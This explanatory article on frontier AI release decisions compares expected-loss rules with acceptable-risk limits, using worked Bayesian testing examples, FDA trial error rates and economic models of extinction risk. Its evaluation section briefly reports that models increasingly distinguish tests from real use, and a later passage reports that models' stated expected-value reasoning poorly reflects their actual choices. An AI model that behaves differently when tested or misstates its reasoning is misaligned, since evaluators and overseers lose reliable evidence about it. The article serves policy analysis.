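# Acceptable-risk limits and expected-loss decisions in frontier AI governance

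## What are the two rules for deciding whether an AI model is safe enough?

Frontier AI governance is the body of laws, company policies and technical practices for managing the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of it concerns whether a developer should release a newly trained model, which means letting other people use it, study it, modify it or build it into their own products. A regulator with the power to block releases faces the same decision. Both the benefits and the harms of release may be large, and the chief worry is catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths, very large economic damage or worse.

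There are two main ways to decide. A developer can release a model if the expected benefit of release is greater than the expected harm. Or a developer or regulator can set in advance the highest probability of catastrophe it will tolerate, and refuse any release above that limit, whatever the benefit. The two rules can lead to opposite decisions about the same model on the same evidence, and they provide different reasons to stop testing it.

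### Why every release accepts some risk

Most of the evidence comes from evaluations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines these as systematic assessments of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerabilities or potential impacts, before or after deployment. Some are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which people or automated systems act as attackers and look for ways to make the model do harm.

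No evaluation can bring the risk to zero. A red team that finds nothing may have had too little time or access, and Bengio and colleagues warn against treating such a result as evidence of low risk. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. In 2025, several developers could not rule out through testing that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards.

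Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies necessarily accept some risk when they deploy a model, whether or not anyone writes the level down. Their example is a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the model's instructions. A company that refused all such risk could never release anything. A developer can still add safeguards, restrict access to vetted users or wait, but each option has its own risk and benefit, so the developer has to apply its rule to each of them.

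### The two rules in symbols

Let B be the expected benefit of release and L the harm that release causes. Nobody knows L beforehand, so the calculation uses the expected loss, written E[L]: the sum of the possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. The expected-loss rule is then

release if B > E[L].

The rule has a second half, about testing: test further only if the result is worth more than the test costs.

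The acceptable-risk limit (from here on, the limit) needs two numbers, a size of harm C that counts as a catastrophe and a maximum probability δ. It is

release only if P(L ≥ C) ≤ δ.

Under this rule, the probability that harm reaches C must not exceed δ. The rule does not include the benefit, B. Benefit may still influence the choice of δ, but once δ is set, a more useful model must meet the same limit.

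In both formulas, L should cover only the harm that release adds. This is usually called marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that developers use different baselines, comparing their models with human performance, their own earlier models or competitors' models. If everyone measures against a baseline that keeps rising, total risk can climb even though each release seems to add little.

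*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating the expected loss from deliberate misuse. For each route an attacker might take, the expected annual harm is the number of attempts per year times the chance that an attempt succeeds times the harm per success. The expected loss is how much higher this harm is with the AI model than without it, summed across routes and scaled for the form of release. The scaling factor is 1 for public access through an online service, less than 1 for access limited to approved users, and possibly more than 1 for publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because people who download the weights can strip out the safeguards. The method is clear, but its inputs are weak. For cyberattacks, many of the values are Anterola and colleagues' own illustrations, and their figure for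 global cybercrime damage without AI, about $500 billion a year, has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number.

A regulator could also cap expected harm itself. The cap would use the same arithmetic as the expected-loss rule but work as a limit, because no amount of benefit would raise it. The two rules therefore differ mainly in whether a larger benefit can justify a larger risk.

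### The chance constraint

The formula P(L ≥ C) ≤ δ is a chance constraint, a requirement that has to hold with at least a stated probability. Charnes and Cooper (1959) introduced the idea in *Chance-Constrained Programming* as a tool for planning under uncertainty. *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972) traces it to Charnes and Cooper's work with a colleague, Symonds, on a plan for Standard Oil of New Jersey to make, store and distribute heating oil, when demand depended on the weather. They first modelled the weather as an opponent in a game, but the resulting plans assumed a malevolent nature that could foresee the company's every move, which was unrealistic. The company's policy was to meet all demand, yet demand in some winters could exceed everything it was able to supply, as had already happened. They therefore needed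 a way to state a policy that would hold almost always.

In the general form, a planner chooses a decision x to minimise expected cost, provided that a policy holds with probability at least α. This condition is written P(g(x, b) ≥ 0) ≥ α, where b is a random quantity, such as the weather, and the function g is zero or positive when the policy holds. A limit of δ on the probability of an AI catastrophe has the same form, since it requires harm to stay below C with probability at least 1 − δ.

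In the original problem, the planner still minimised an expected cost, and the chance constraint only ruled out some plans first. The two rules are therefore compatible in principle, because a developer could require a model to pass the limit and also require B > E[L]. When the oil company in the original problem could not meet demand, outside parties took extraordinary measures and the crisis passed. A policy that fails once in a thousand winters is tolerable if somebody can repair the failure, but some of the harms at issue in AI may be impossible to repair.

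### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

Policy documents use "threshold" for three different things, and only a risk threshold is an acceptable-risk limit. It sets how likely and how severe a harm may be. Koessler and colleagues cite one from American aviation, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

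A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one from the developer Anthropic, which a model crosses if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This threshold does not include the probability of harm. Whether such a model leads to deaths also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access and how well society has prepared. OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe similar dangers but set different kinds of threshold. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks is based on what a model can do, such as automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's is based on additional expected harm at severe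 scale. Anterola and colleagues observe that a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without yet crossing Google DeepMind's.

A compute threshold, which limits the amount of calculation used to train a model, is an even less direct measure of risk. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists that figure among current regulatory thresholds. The United States had a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ under an executive order that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls "former". Compute thresholds are practical because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes, developers can estimate training compute before they build the model, and outsiders may be able to verify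 it. But better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, and training compute doesn't reflect how people will use the model. The same report therefore advises against using training compute alone.

Koessler and colleagues give compute, capability and risk thresholds different roles. Compute thresholds are a first filter for which models deserve scrutiny, and capability thresholds trigger safeguards. Risk thresholds would be the ideal basis for the decision, but estimates of AI risk are not yet reliable enough to be the only basis, so for now risk thresholds are mainly useful for setting capability thresholds. Starting from an acceptable level of risk, the developer maps how a model's abilities could lead to actual harm, then sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk would exceed the acceptable level.

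This seems a sensible division of labour, though it depends heavily on the mapping. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid much less attention to how likely that harm was. Capability thresholds are nonetheless the most common kind in developers' safety policies, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body. Anyone applying either rule to a real model will usually start with evidence about what the model can do, and will have to estimate a probability from it.

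### A worked example

A simple invented case lets us compare the rules with numbers. A developer has finished a model but does not know whether it is safe or unsafe. Releasing it brings the same benefit either way, but also causes harm if the model is unsafe.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Benefit of release (B) | $10 billion |
| Harm if the model is unsafe (H) | $1 trillion |
| Starting probability that the model is unsafe (p) | 0.5% |
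| Chance that one round of testing flags an unsafe model | 80% |
| Chance that one round wrongly flags a safe model | 10% |
| Cost of one round, in delay | $1 billion |
| Acceptable-risk limit (δ) | 0.1% |

The rounds are assumed to be independent given the model's true state. If the model is unsafe, for instance, missing the danger in one round doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. This setup is optimistic about testing, because real evaluations of the same model may share blind spots and nobody knows their error rates this exactly.

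The 0.5% is also invented, and real estimates offer little guidance on what it should be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares expert estimates of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe (0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050) with an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. These figures cover AI as a whole over many years, so they do not give a probability for one release.

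Under the expected-loss rule, the expected loss is p × H and the net value of release is B − pH. This is zero when

p = B / H = $10 billion / $1 trillion = 1%.

The break-even probability is 1%, and the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss only below that level. At the starting probability of 0.5%, the expected loss is $5 billion and the net gain is $5 billion, so the expected-loss rule permits release.

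The acceptable-risk limit uses a threshold for catastrophe, C, which we set at $1 trillion. Harm is either zero or $1 trillion, so the probability of catastrophe is p. Here p is 0.5%, five times the limit of 0.1%, so this rule forbids release. The developer and a regulator could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about whether to release the model if they applied different rules.

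The expected-loss rule is sometimes stricter than the limit. A much less useful model, with a benefit of $100 million and a 0.05% chance of causing the same $1 trillion harm, easily passes the limit. But its expected loss is $500 million, five times the benefit, so the expected-loss rule forbids release.

The rules also respond differently to the size of the disaster. If the harm in the original example were $10 trillion, the break-even probability would fall to 0.1%, the same as the limit, and both rules would forbid release at a 0.5% probability of disaster. The limit would stay at 0.1% because it applies equally to any harm of C or more.

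The analysis so far leaves out the tests, which cost the developer $1 billion per round. A clean result would lower the probability that the model is unsafe, and a flag would raise it. Neither would be conclusive, since one round misses a fifth of unsafe models and flags a tenth of safe ones, but more rounds would help.

Regulators face the same problem, but without clear numbers. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, examine how much testing European law can justifiably require of developers, and conclude that there is no clear scientific method for deciding. They suggest starting with inexpensive tests. For example, to find out whether a model can discover and exploit software flaws, a regulator might first require a simple test that points the model to the code containing a planted flaw. A model that fails even this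 test is unlikely to succeed in real conditions. If the model succeeds, the regulator can move on to more realistic and more expensive tests until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. Mougan and colleagues also want the information from each test weighed against its burden.

Testing can stop on two different grounds, which resemble the two rules. Weighing information against burden is close to the expected-loss rule, under which testing ends when another round is not worth the burden. Continuing until confidence is sufficient is closer to the limit, under which testing ends once the evidence indicates that the risk is below a stated figure. In the example, one rule already allows the developer to release the model and the other does not. This leaves open how many rounds of testing the developer should run and what results would be enough to stop.

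## When does an expected-loss rule say to stop testing?

Under an expected-loss rule, a developer stops testing when no further round of tests, or series of rounds, is worth its cost. In the worked example, a round costs $1 billion in delay. It is less obvious what a round is worth, because testing does not make the model safer. It only changes what the developer believes, so its value comes entirely from the chance that the result changes the decision. (A developer may also use test results to repair the model. That is a separate benefit, which the example leaves out.)

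In decision theory, the value of information is how much a test is expected to improve the outcome of a decision, before subtracting the cost of the test. In *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020) credit the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied statistical decision theory* (1961), a book on the economics of sampling.

### What one round is worth

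The calculation starts from a prior, the probability that the developer assigns before the test, which is 0.5% in the example. If a real developer has no earlier estimate, Mougan and colleagues suggest using early indicators, such as the model's training data, development techniques and planned scale of deployment.

The next step is to work out how likely each result is. A round flags 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so

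P(flag) = 0.005 × 0.8 + 0.995 × 0.1 = 10.35%,

and the model passes the other 89.65% of the time. Bayes' theorem then gives the updated probability that the model is unsafe. Of the 10.35% of cases with a flag, 0.4 percentage points come from unsafe models, so the probability after a flag is 0.4 / 10.35, or 3.86%. After a pass it is 0.1 / 89.65, or 0.11%.

The developer picks the better action for each result. The break-even probability is 1%, so the developer releases after a pass and withholds after a flag.

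| Result | Chance of this result | Probability unsafe afterwards | Best action | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 89.65% | 0.11% | Release | $8.88 billion |
| Flag | 10.35% | 3.86% | Withhold | $0 |

Averaging over the results gives about $7.97 billion, compared with $5 billion for releasing without a test. The round is therefore worth about $2.97 billion and costs $1 billion, so the developer should run it.

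Adding up the round's gains and losses gives the same figure. The round catches an unsafe model 0.4% of the time, and each catch saves $990 billion (the $1 trillion harm less the $10 billion benefit), for an expected saving of $3.96 billion. But it also stops a safe model 9.95% of the time, which forfeits the $10 billion benefit, for an expected loss of about $1 billion.

With a perfect test, the developer would release every safe model and no unsafe one, for an expected value of 99.5% × $10 billion = $9.95 billion, which is $4.95 billion more than releasing without a test. This difference is the value of perfect information, and *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* describes it as an upper bound on what any survey or investigation could be worth. The developer can therefore reject any evaluation that would cost more than $4.95 billion in delay without estimating its accuracy.

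These comparisons assume a risk-neutral developer, who cares only about the expected sum, not how widely the outcomes vary. Pozzi and colleagues point out that a risk-averse decision-maker cannot simply compare the value of a test with its price. It would have to include the price in every possible outcome and redo the calculation.

### Why free information cannot hurt on average

If the testing round were free, running it would not increase the developer's expected loss. This holds for any test and any prior, provided the developer can choose its best action afterwards. Pozzi and colleagues prove this in two ways.

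Their main proof looks at how the value of the decision depends on the developer's belief. Let p be the probability that the model is unsafe. Releasing is worth 10 − 1,000p in billions of dollars, which is a straight line in p, and withholding is worth zero, which is another. The developer takes whichever is higher, so the value of the decision is

V(p) = max(0, 10 − 1,000p).

On a graph, V falls from $10 billion at p = 0 to zero at p = 1%, and is flat from there on. The higher of several straight lines always makes a convex curve, meaning that a straight line drawn between any two points on it never passes below it. (Pozzi and colleagues work with losses instead of values, so their curve is the same shape upside down, and concave.)

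The proof also uses the fact that the possible beliefs after a test, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the belief before it. Here, 89.65% × 0.11% plus 10.35% × 3.86% comes to 0.5%, the prior. Testing therefore replaces one point on the curve, at 0.5%, with a chance of landing on either of two points, one on each side. The expected value after testing lies on the straight line between those two points, which never runs below the curve. At 0.5% the line is at $7.97 billion and the curve is at $5 billion, so the round is worth the difference, $2.97 billion.

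If both results leave the developer on the same straight segment of the curve, there is no gap. The same action is better whichever result occurs, so the test has zero value.

The other proof compares the plans available with and without the test. With two actions and two test results, the developer has four plans: always release ($5 billion), never release (zero), release only after a pass ($7.97 billion) and release only after a flag (a loss of about $2.97 billion). Without the test, only the first two are possible. A free test adds options and removes none, so the best available plan cannot get worse.

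The result holds only on average, and in a particular case the test may well mislead. The test in the example blocks a safe model about one time in ten. The result also assumes that the developer knows how accurate the test is. Suppose the developer believes the error rates in the example, but the test really flags 10% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. Acting on the results would then cut the expected value from $5 billion to $4.5 billion, even before the cost of the delay. Finally, the proof fails, and free information can have negative value, when an outside rule forbids some actions at some levels of belief, as an acceptable-risk limit does.

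### When the next round is not worth running

Suppose the model passes the first round, so the probability that it is unsafe is now 0.11%. The $1 billion already spent is irrelevant to the next decision. As *Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling* (2007) explains, the only question at any point is whether to take more samples.

Another round of testing is worth nothing because the developer would release the model whatever the result. Another pass would lower the probability further, and a flag would raise it only to 0.89%, still below the break-even probability of 1%.

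Two more rounds could change the decision, because two flags in a row would raise the probability to 6.7%. The developer would run the second round only if the first produced a flag, since otherwise the second wouldn't matter. This plan is worth about $0.61 billion, but its expected cost is about $1.10 billion, which is $1 billion for the first round plus a 10% chance of paying for the second. The developer should therefore stop testing and release the model.

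Planning several more rounds does not justify further testing. However the developer followed it up, the next round could save at most the expected loss from unsafe models it would flag, which is 0.11% × 80% × $990 billion, or about $0.88 billion. This is less than the round costs. If the model passed, a further round could save even less. At this stopping point, the probability that the model is unsafe is still slightly above the example's 0.1% limit, so a developer under that limit could not yet release it.

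If the first round instead produces a flag, the probability is 3.86%, and a developer forced to decide at once would withhold the model. One more round alone would only break even, since it is worth exactly the $1 billion it costs. But the developer should retest, because a plan of up to two more rounds, with release only if the model passes both, is worth about $6.26 billion and costs about $1.87 billion on average.

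A developer who follows that advice still counts the earlier flag, rather than just retesting until it gets a pass. A flag followed by two passes leaves a probability of 0.20%, against 0.02% for two passes alone. But the advice depends heavily on the example's assumption that the rounds are independent. If the same errors tend to recur across rounds, the developer learns much less from retesting.

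The example also shows why a developer should look more than one round ahead. *Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling* gives a stopping procedure that considers up to K further samples, and a larger K may lead to better decisions. The standard way to find the best plan is backward induction, which starts from the last possible round, works out the best action for every state of the evidence, and then steps back one round at a time. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that when a few summary numbers capture all the relevant evidence, backward induction produces a table that a computer can fill in. In the example, those numbers are the counts of passes and flags.

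One shortcut for deciding when to stop comes from A/B testing, in which companies show different users different versions of a product to find out which does better. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) describes a rule that Stucchio introduced in 2015, which ends a test once the expected regret of the better option falls below a chosen tolerance. Expected regret is the average amount lost by not knowing the truth, so it equals the value of perfect information. In the AI example, it falls from $4.95 billion to $1.10 billion after one pass. With a tolerance of $1 billion, the developer would test again, although the full calculation shows that another round would be a waste.

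A shortcut for testing neural networks, from *AdaStop* (2026), does better here. It stops testing when the estimated rate of finding faults falls below c/v, where c is the cost of another test and v is the value of finding a fault. In the AI example, c/v is $1 billion / $990 billion, or about 0.10%. The chance that the next round catches an unsafe model is 0.4% at the start and 0.09% after the model passes one round, so the developer would correctly test once and stop. *AdaStop* also includes a cautious version, which waits until the upper end of a confidence interval for the fault rate is below c/v. It is less likely to stop too early but uses more of the testing budget.

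### Why a little testing can be worthless

After the first pass, one further round of testing is worth nothing, but two together are worth $0.61 billion. This differs from most goods, where the first unit is worth the most and each later one adds less.

Radner and Stiglitz showed in 1984 that the oddity is quite general. Their result, as summarised in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, is that the marginal value of a small amount of information is zero. Since free information never hurts, any useful information must have increasing returns over some range. Whitmeyer (2024) gives the intuition in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. When there are only a few possible actions, each is best over a range of beliefs. Evidence that moves a belief slightly within that range doesn't change the best action, so it has no value.

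The same thing happens with weak tests. Go back to the start of the example, at 0.5%, and keep the false-alarm rate at 10%, but let the share of unsafe models that a round detects, s, vary. The round is then worth

$4.95 billion × s − $0.995 billion,

or zero if that is negative. A round that detects fewer than about 20% of unsafe models is worthless, because even a flag would leave the probability below 1%. Detection has to reach about 40% before the round is worth its $1 billion cost. A developer could run a weak evaluation, publish the results and learn nothing that bears on release.

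The original proof assumed a finite number of possible states and test results, which rules out many realistic problems. Chade and Schlee (2002), in *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, found conditions under which the result holds more broadly. Whitmeyer argues that the result depends on how one measures the amount of information, and measures a test's size by how far it is expected to move beliefs from the prior. If the decision-maker can choose the most useful test of each size, even the smallest amount of information has positive value, and returns never increase. If someone else picks the least useful test of each size, the first small amount is almost always worthless.

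A test that provides little information on average can still be useful if it has a small chance of revealing something decisive. At the start of the example, knowing for certain whether the model is safe would be worth $4.95 billion, so a spot check with a 1% chance of revealing this would be worth about $50 million. After the first pass, a test that caught only 10% of unsafe models but never flagged a safe one would be worth about $110 million, while an ordinary round, which catches 80%, is worth nothing. For a developer already inclined to release, a low false-alarm rate can therefore matter more than a high detection rate, because a flag has to be convincing enough to change the developer's mind.

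### How the stopping point moves

The developer in the example stops after one pass because of the numbers assumed. The table below changes one of these numbers at a time and shows how many passes in a row the developer would need before releasing the model.

| Assumption changed | Best action with no tests | Passes in a row needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (original example) | Release | 1 |
| Cost of a round: $4 billion | Release | 0 |
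| Cost of a round: $500 million | Release | 2 |
| Harm: $100 billion | Release | 0 |
| Harm: $10 trillion | Withhold | 3 |
| Prior: 0.1% | Release | 0 |
| Prior: 5% | Withhold | 3 |
| Prior: 80% | Withhold | Not worth testing |

A developer that expects to lose more from delay, for example because competitors are about to release similar models, will stop testing sooner. If delay costs $4 billion a round, testing costs more than it is worth and the developer releases the model untested. At $500 million, the two-round plan that was too expensive after the first pass becomes just worth its cost. Whether the developer should count its own lost sales or only the loss to society is a separate question, and the answer can considerably change how much it tests.

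More testing becomes worthwhile as the harm grows, but the increase is not smooth. If the harm is $10 trillion, one pass lowers the probability to 0.11%, still above the break-even probability of 0.1%, so a single round has no value. A two-round plan is worth about $6.06 billion and costs about $1.90 billion. After two passes, a third round is also worth running, but only because the developer can retest if it produces a flag.

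Testing is worth paying for only when the developer's prior is far enough from certainty in either direction. If the developer is already nearly sure that the model is safe, too little risk remains to justify a test. At a 0.1% prior probability that the model is unsafe, even perfect information would be worth only $0.99 billion. If the developer is nearly sure that the model is unsafe, passing enough rounds to reverse the decision is too unlikely and too expensive. Pozzi and colleagues conclude more generally that when information has a cost, nobody should buy it if their beliefs are close enough to certainty.

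This makes the prior a weak point of the rule. A developer that starts from 0.1% instead of 0.5% can justify releasing without any tests, even though tests might have shown that the prior was wrong. The calculation also treats every probability as known, but the probabilities of AI catastrophes rarely are.

AI models working as agents may also have to decide whether to check something before acting. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, gave frontier models simulated deployment decisions in which they could first obtain safety evidence, at varying cost. As the expected-loss rule would recommend, the models inspected the evidence much more often when the possible harm was severe, and less often when inspection was costly. But they responded only weakly to probability. Raising the stated chance of a problem from 10% to 70% changed the inspection rate by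 at most 21 percentage points. The models still mostly explained their choices with expected-value reasoning, so an agent's explanation is poor evidence that it has weighed the probabilities properly.

### Drug trials: deriving the error rate from the harms

Drug regulation uses a fixed error rate much like an acceptable-risk limit. A standard trial can have at most a 2.5% chance of concluding that an ineffective drug works, whether the drug treats a mild illness or a fatal one. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), says that conventional trials almost always follow this standard. The standard comes largely from custom. Lee, a biostatistician at the Harvard School of Public Health, saw no logic in the closely related 5% convention beyond a general agreement that the number should not be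 large.

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked what the error rate would be if regulators chose it to minimise expected harm to patients. The working-paper version, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), sets out the method. In its model, half the patients in a trial take the drug and half take a placebo or an existing treatment. The drug has either a benefit of a given size or harmful side effects and no benefit, and each possibility starts with a probability of 50%.

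The model counts harm after the trial and during it. After the trial, approving an ineffective drug exposes patients to side effects, and rejecting an effective one leaves them with the disease. During the trial, an ineffective drug harms the people taking it. If the drug is effective, each additional patient in the trial delays approval for everyone who needs it. Montazerhodjat and Lo set the harm from this delay at 0.004% of the total harm of rejecting the drug for each patient added to each group, so a trial with 1,000 patients per group causes 4% of that harm through delay. They chose the trial size and the standard of proof together to minimise total expected harm.

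They measured the harms using 2010 US data on deaths and disability. They scored the severity of each disease from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), and scored the side effects of medical treatment at 0.07 for every disease. They did this for 25 leading causes of early death, including the following.

| Disease | Severity | Optimal chance of approving an ineffective drug | Optimal patients per group |
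|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

By this analysis, the 2.5% standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and about twice as lenient as it should be for prostate cancer. The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, and supports the same conclusion.

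Under the stopping rule, a trial for pancreatic cancer should be less than half the size of one for prostate cancer (last column), because waiting does more harm to people with a deadlier disease. The error rate for pancreatic cancer is high because wrongly rejecting a drug does about ten times as much harm per patient as wrongly approving one (0.71 against 0.07). On those figures, approval is the better choice until the probability that the drug is ineffective exceeds 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.07), or about 91%. This break-even probability is about 42% for prostate cancer.

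Montazerhodjat and Lo also ran the calculation in reverse to find a disease for which the conventional standard would be optimal. For a trial with a 2.5% error rate and a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug, that disease would have about 17,500 patients and a severity of 0.02, milder than any of the 25. Anyone who sets a fixed limit implies how they value the harms on each side, even if they don't state it, and others can work out that value with the same kind of calculation.

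The results are sensitive to the prior, however. Raising the initial probability that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50% to 60% raises the optimal error rate from 27.9% to 51.2%, which means an ineffective drug would be more likely than not to win approval. The single score for side effects is also crude, since a highly toxic drug and a mild one get the same 0.07. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patient representatives could advise the regulator on the costs of each error, with officials making the final decision. Disagreements over these inputs are at least partly about measurable things, because hospitals and statistical agencies record deaths and disability from each disease every year, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

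The FDA's draft guidance on trials that use Bayesian statistics includes minimising expected loss as one option for setting success criteria. The loss can cover both safety and effectiveness, and regulators can consider how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist. But the guidance is not binding, and 2.5% remains the usual standard.

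## How much catastrophic risk do cost-benefit calculations accept for AI?

The expected-loss rule depends on a break-even probability, which was 1% in the worked example. A few economists and philosophers have tried to calculate it for much larger stakes, weighing rapid growth or much longer lives against human extinction. Their answers range from below 1% to 97%, depending heavily on their assumptions. These figures are for the arrival of advanced AI as a whole, so they don't apply directly to the release of one model.

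### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models a society that can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption per person by 10% but carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. If humanity survives, it keeps the higher consumption forever. Population size and the discount rate don't affect how long the society should run the AI, because they scale the gains and losses equally.

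Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the annual risk of extinction and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American today, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should stop using the AI when v reaches g/δ, which is 10% / 1% = 10.

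How soon v reaches 10 depends on the curvature of utility, written γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by half if γ is 1, by three-quarters if γ is 2 and by seven-eighths if γ is 3. Jones uses the standard formula

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

with log c in place of the second term when γ is 1. Death has a utility of zero, and Jones sets the constant ū so that v is 6 today. If γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū, however rich people become.

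| Curvature (γ) | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With γ at 1, a one-in-three chance of extinction is acceptable. But if the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5, which is below today's value of 6, so society should never switch the AI on, for any γ in the table. Experts cannot distinguish a 1% annual risk from a 2% one, yet that difference lowers the acceptable total risk from 33% to zero.

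### When AI also lengthens life

Jones's second model has a single gamble in place of a continuing risk. Society either adopts the AI, and everyone dies at once with probability δ, or carries on without it. The break-even probability is

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI, if it goes well).

Here the model includes future generations. It adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date and discounts it at an effective 2% a year after allowing for births and deaths. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately. AI may also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy to 200 years.

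| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Infinite wealth is worth little when γ is 2 because, on Jones's figures, ordinary growth of 2% a year already delivers about 93% of the greatest welfare that consumption could provide. AI can add only the remaining 7% or so. The value of longer life, by contrast, does not shrink as people get richer, because a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction both mean more years of life.

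Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, found a similar divide in a model where the risk of extinction rises with consumption up to a ceiling. With curvature above 1, a planner tolerates very little risk however much AI speeds up growth. At 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more, and the amount depends more on the growth rate. This supports Jones's result but does not show which curvature is right. Jones prefers values above 1, partly because at 1 or below a planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption.

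Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the break-even probability. Jones lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 0.55% for the case of infinite consumption. With γ at 3 and no change in life expectancy, the break-even probability falls from 2.6% to 0.9%, because extinction would now destroy a more valuable future. But if AI also halves the death rate, the break-even probability rises to 91%. In this model, a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, which cuts the effective discount rate to 0.05% and makes the future about eleven times as valuable. A simpler version, in which the number of births is fixed and nobody discounts, gives 50%. Assuming that AI halves the death rate can therefore raise the break-even probability a hundredfold, but the size of the effect depends on how the model treats population.

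Jones notes that these calculations leave out the option of waiting while safety work lowers the risk. They apply only once waiting no longer helps. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include this option and calculated how long society should pause. In 2025 Houlden reported that the code had returned local optima instead of the best overall answer, and that in a corrected version pausing was optimal in some cases.

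### How much to spend on lowering the risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) takes AI development as given and asks how much it is worth spending to make AI safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US economic output per person (about $85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, that would justify spending 5–10% of income each year if the spending were fully effective.

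Spending probably would not eliminate the risk, so Jones adds a limit on what money can achieve. In the baseline case, the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. Jones sets γ at 2, discounts the future by about 1% a year and gives future generations no weight. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

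Jones also ran 10 million simulations with a range of values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. In the baseline case, optimal spending falls to zero if the initial risk is 0.1% rather than 1%. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present population, baseline optimal spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

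Jones's two papers are compatible. A society may be right both to accept a 1% risk in exchange for AI's benefits and to spend heavily on reducing that risk.

### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

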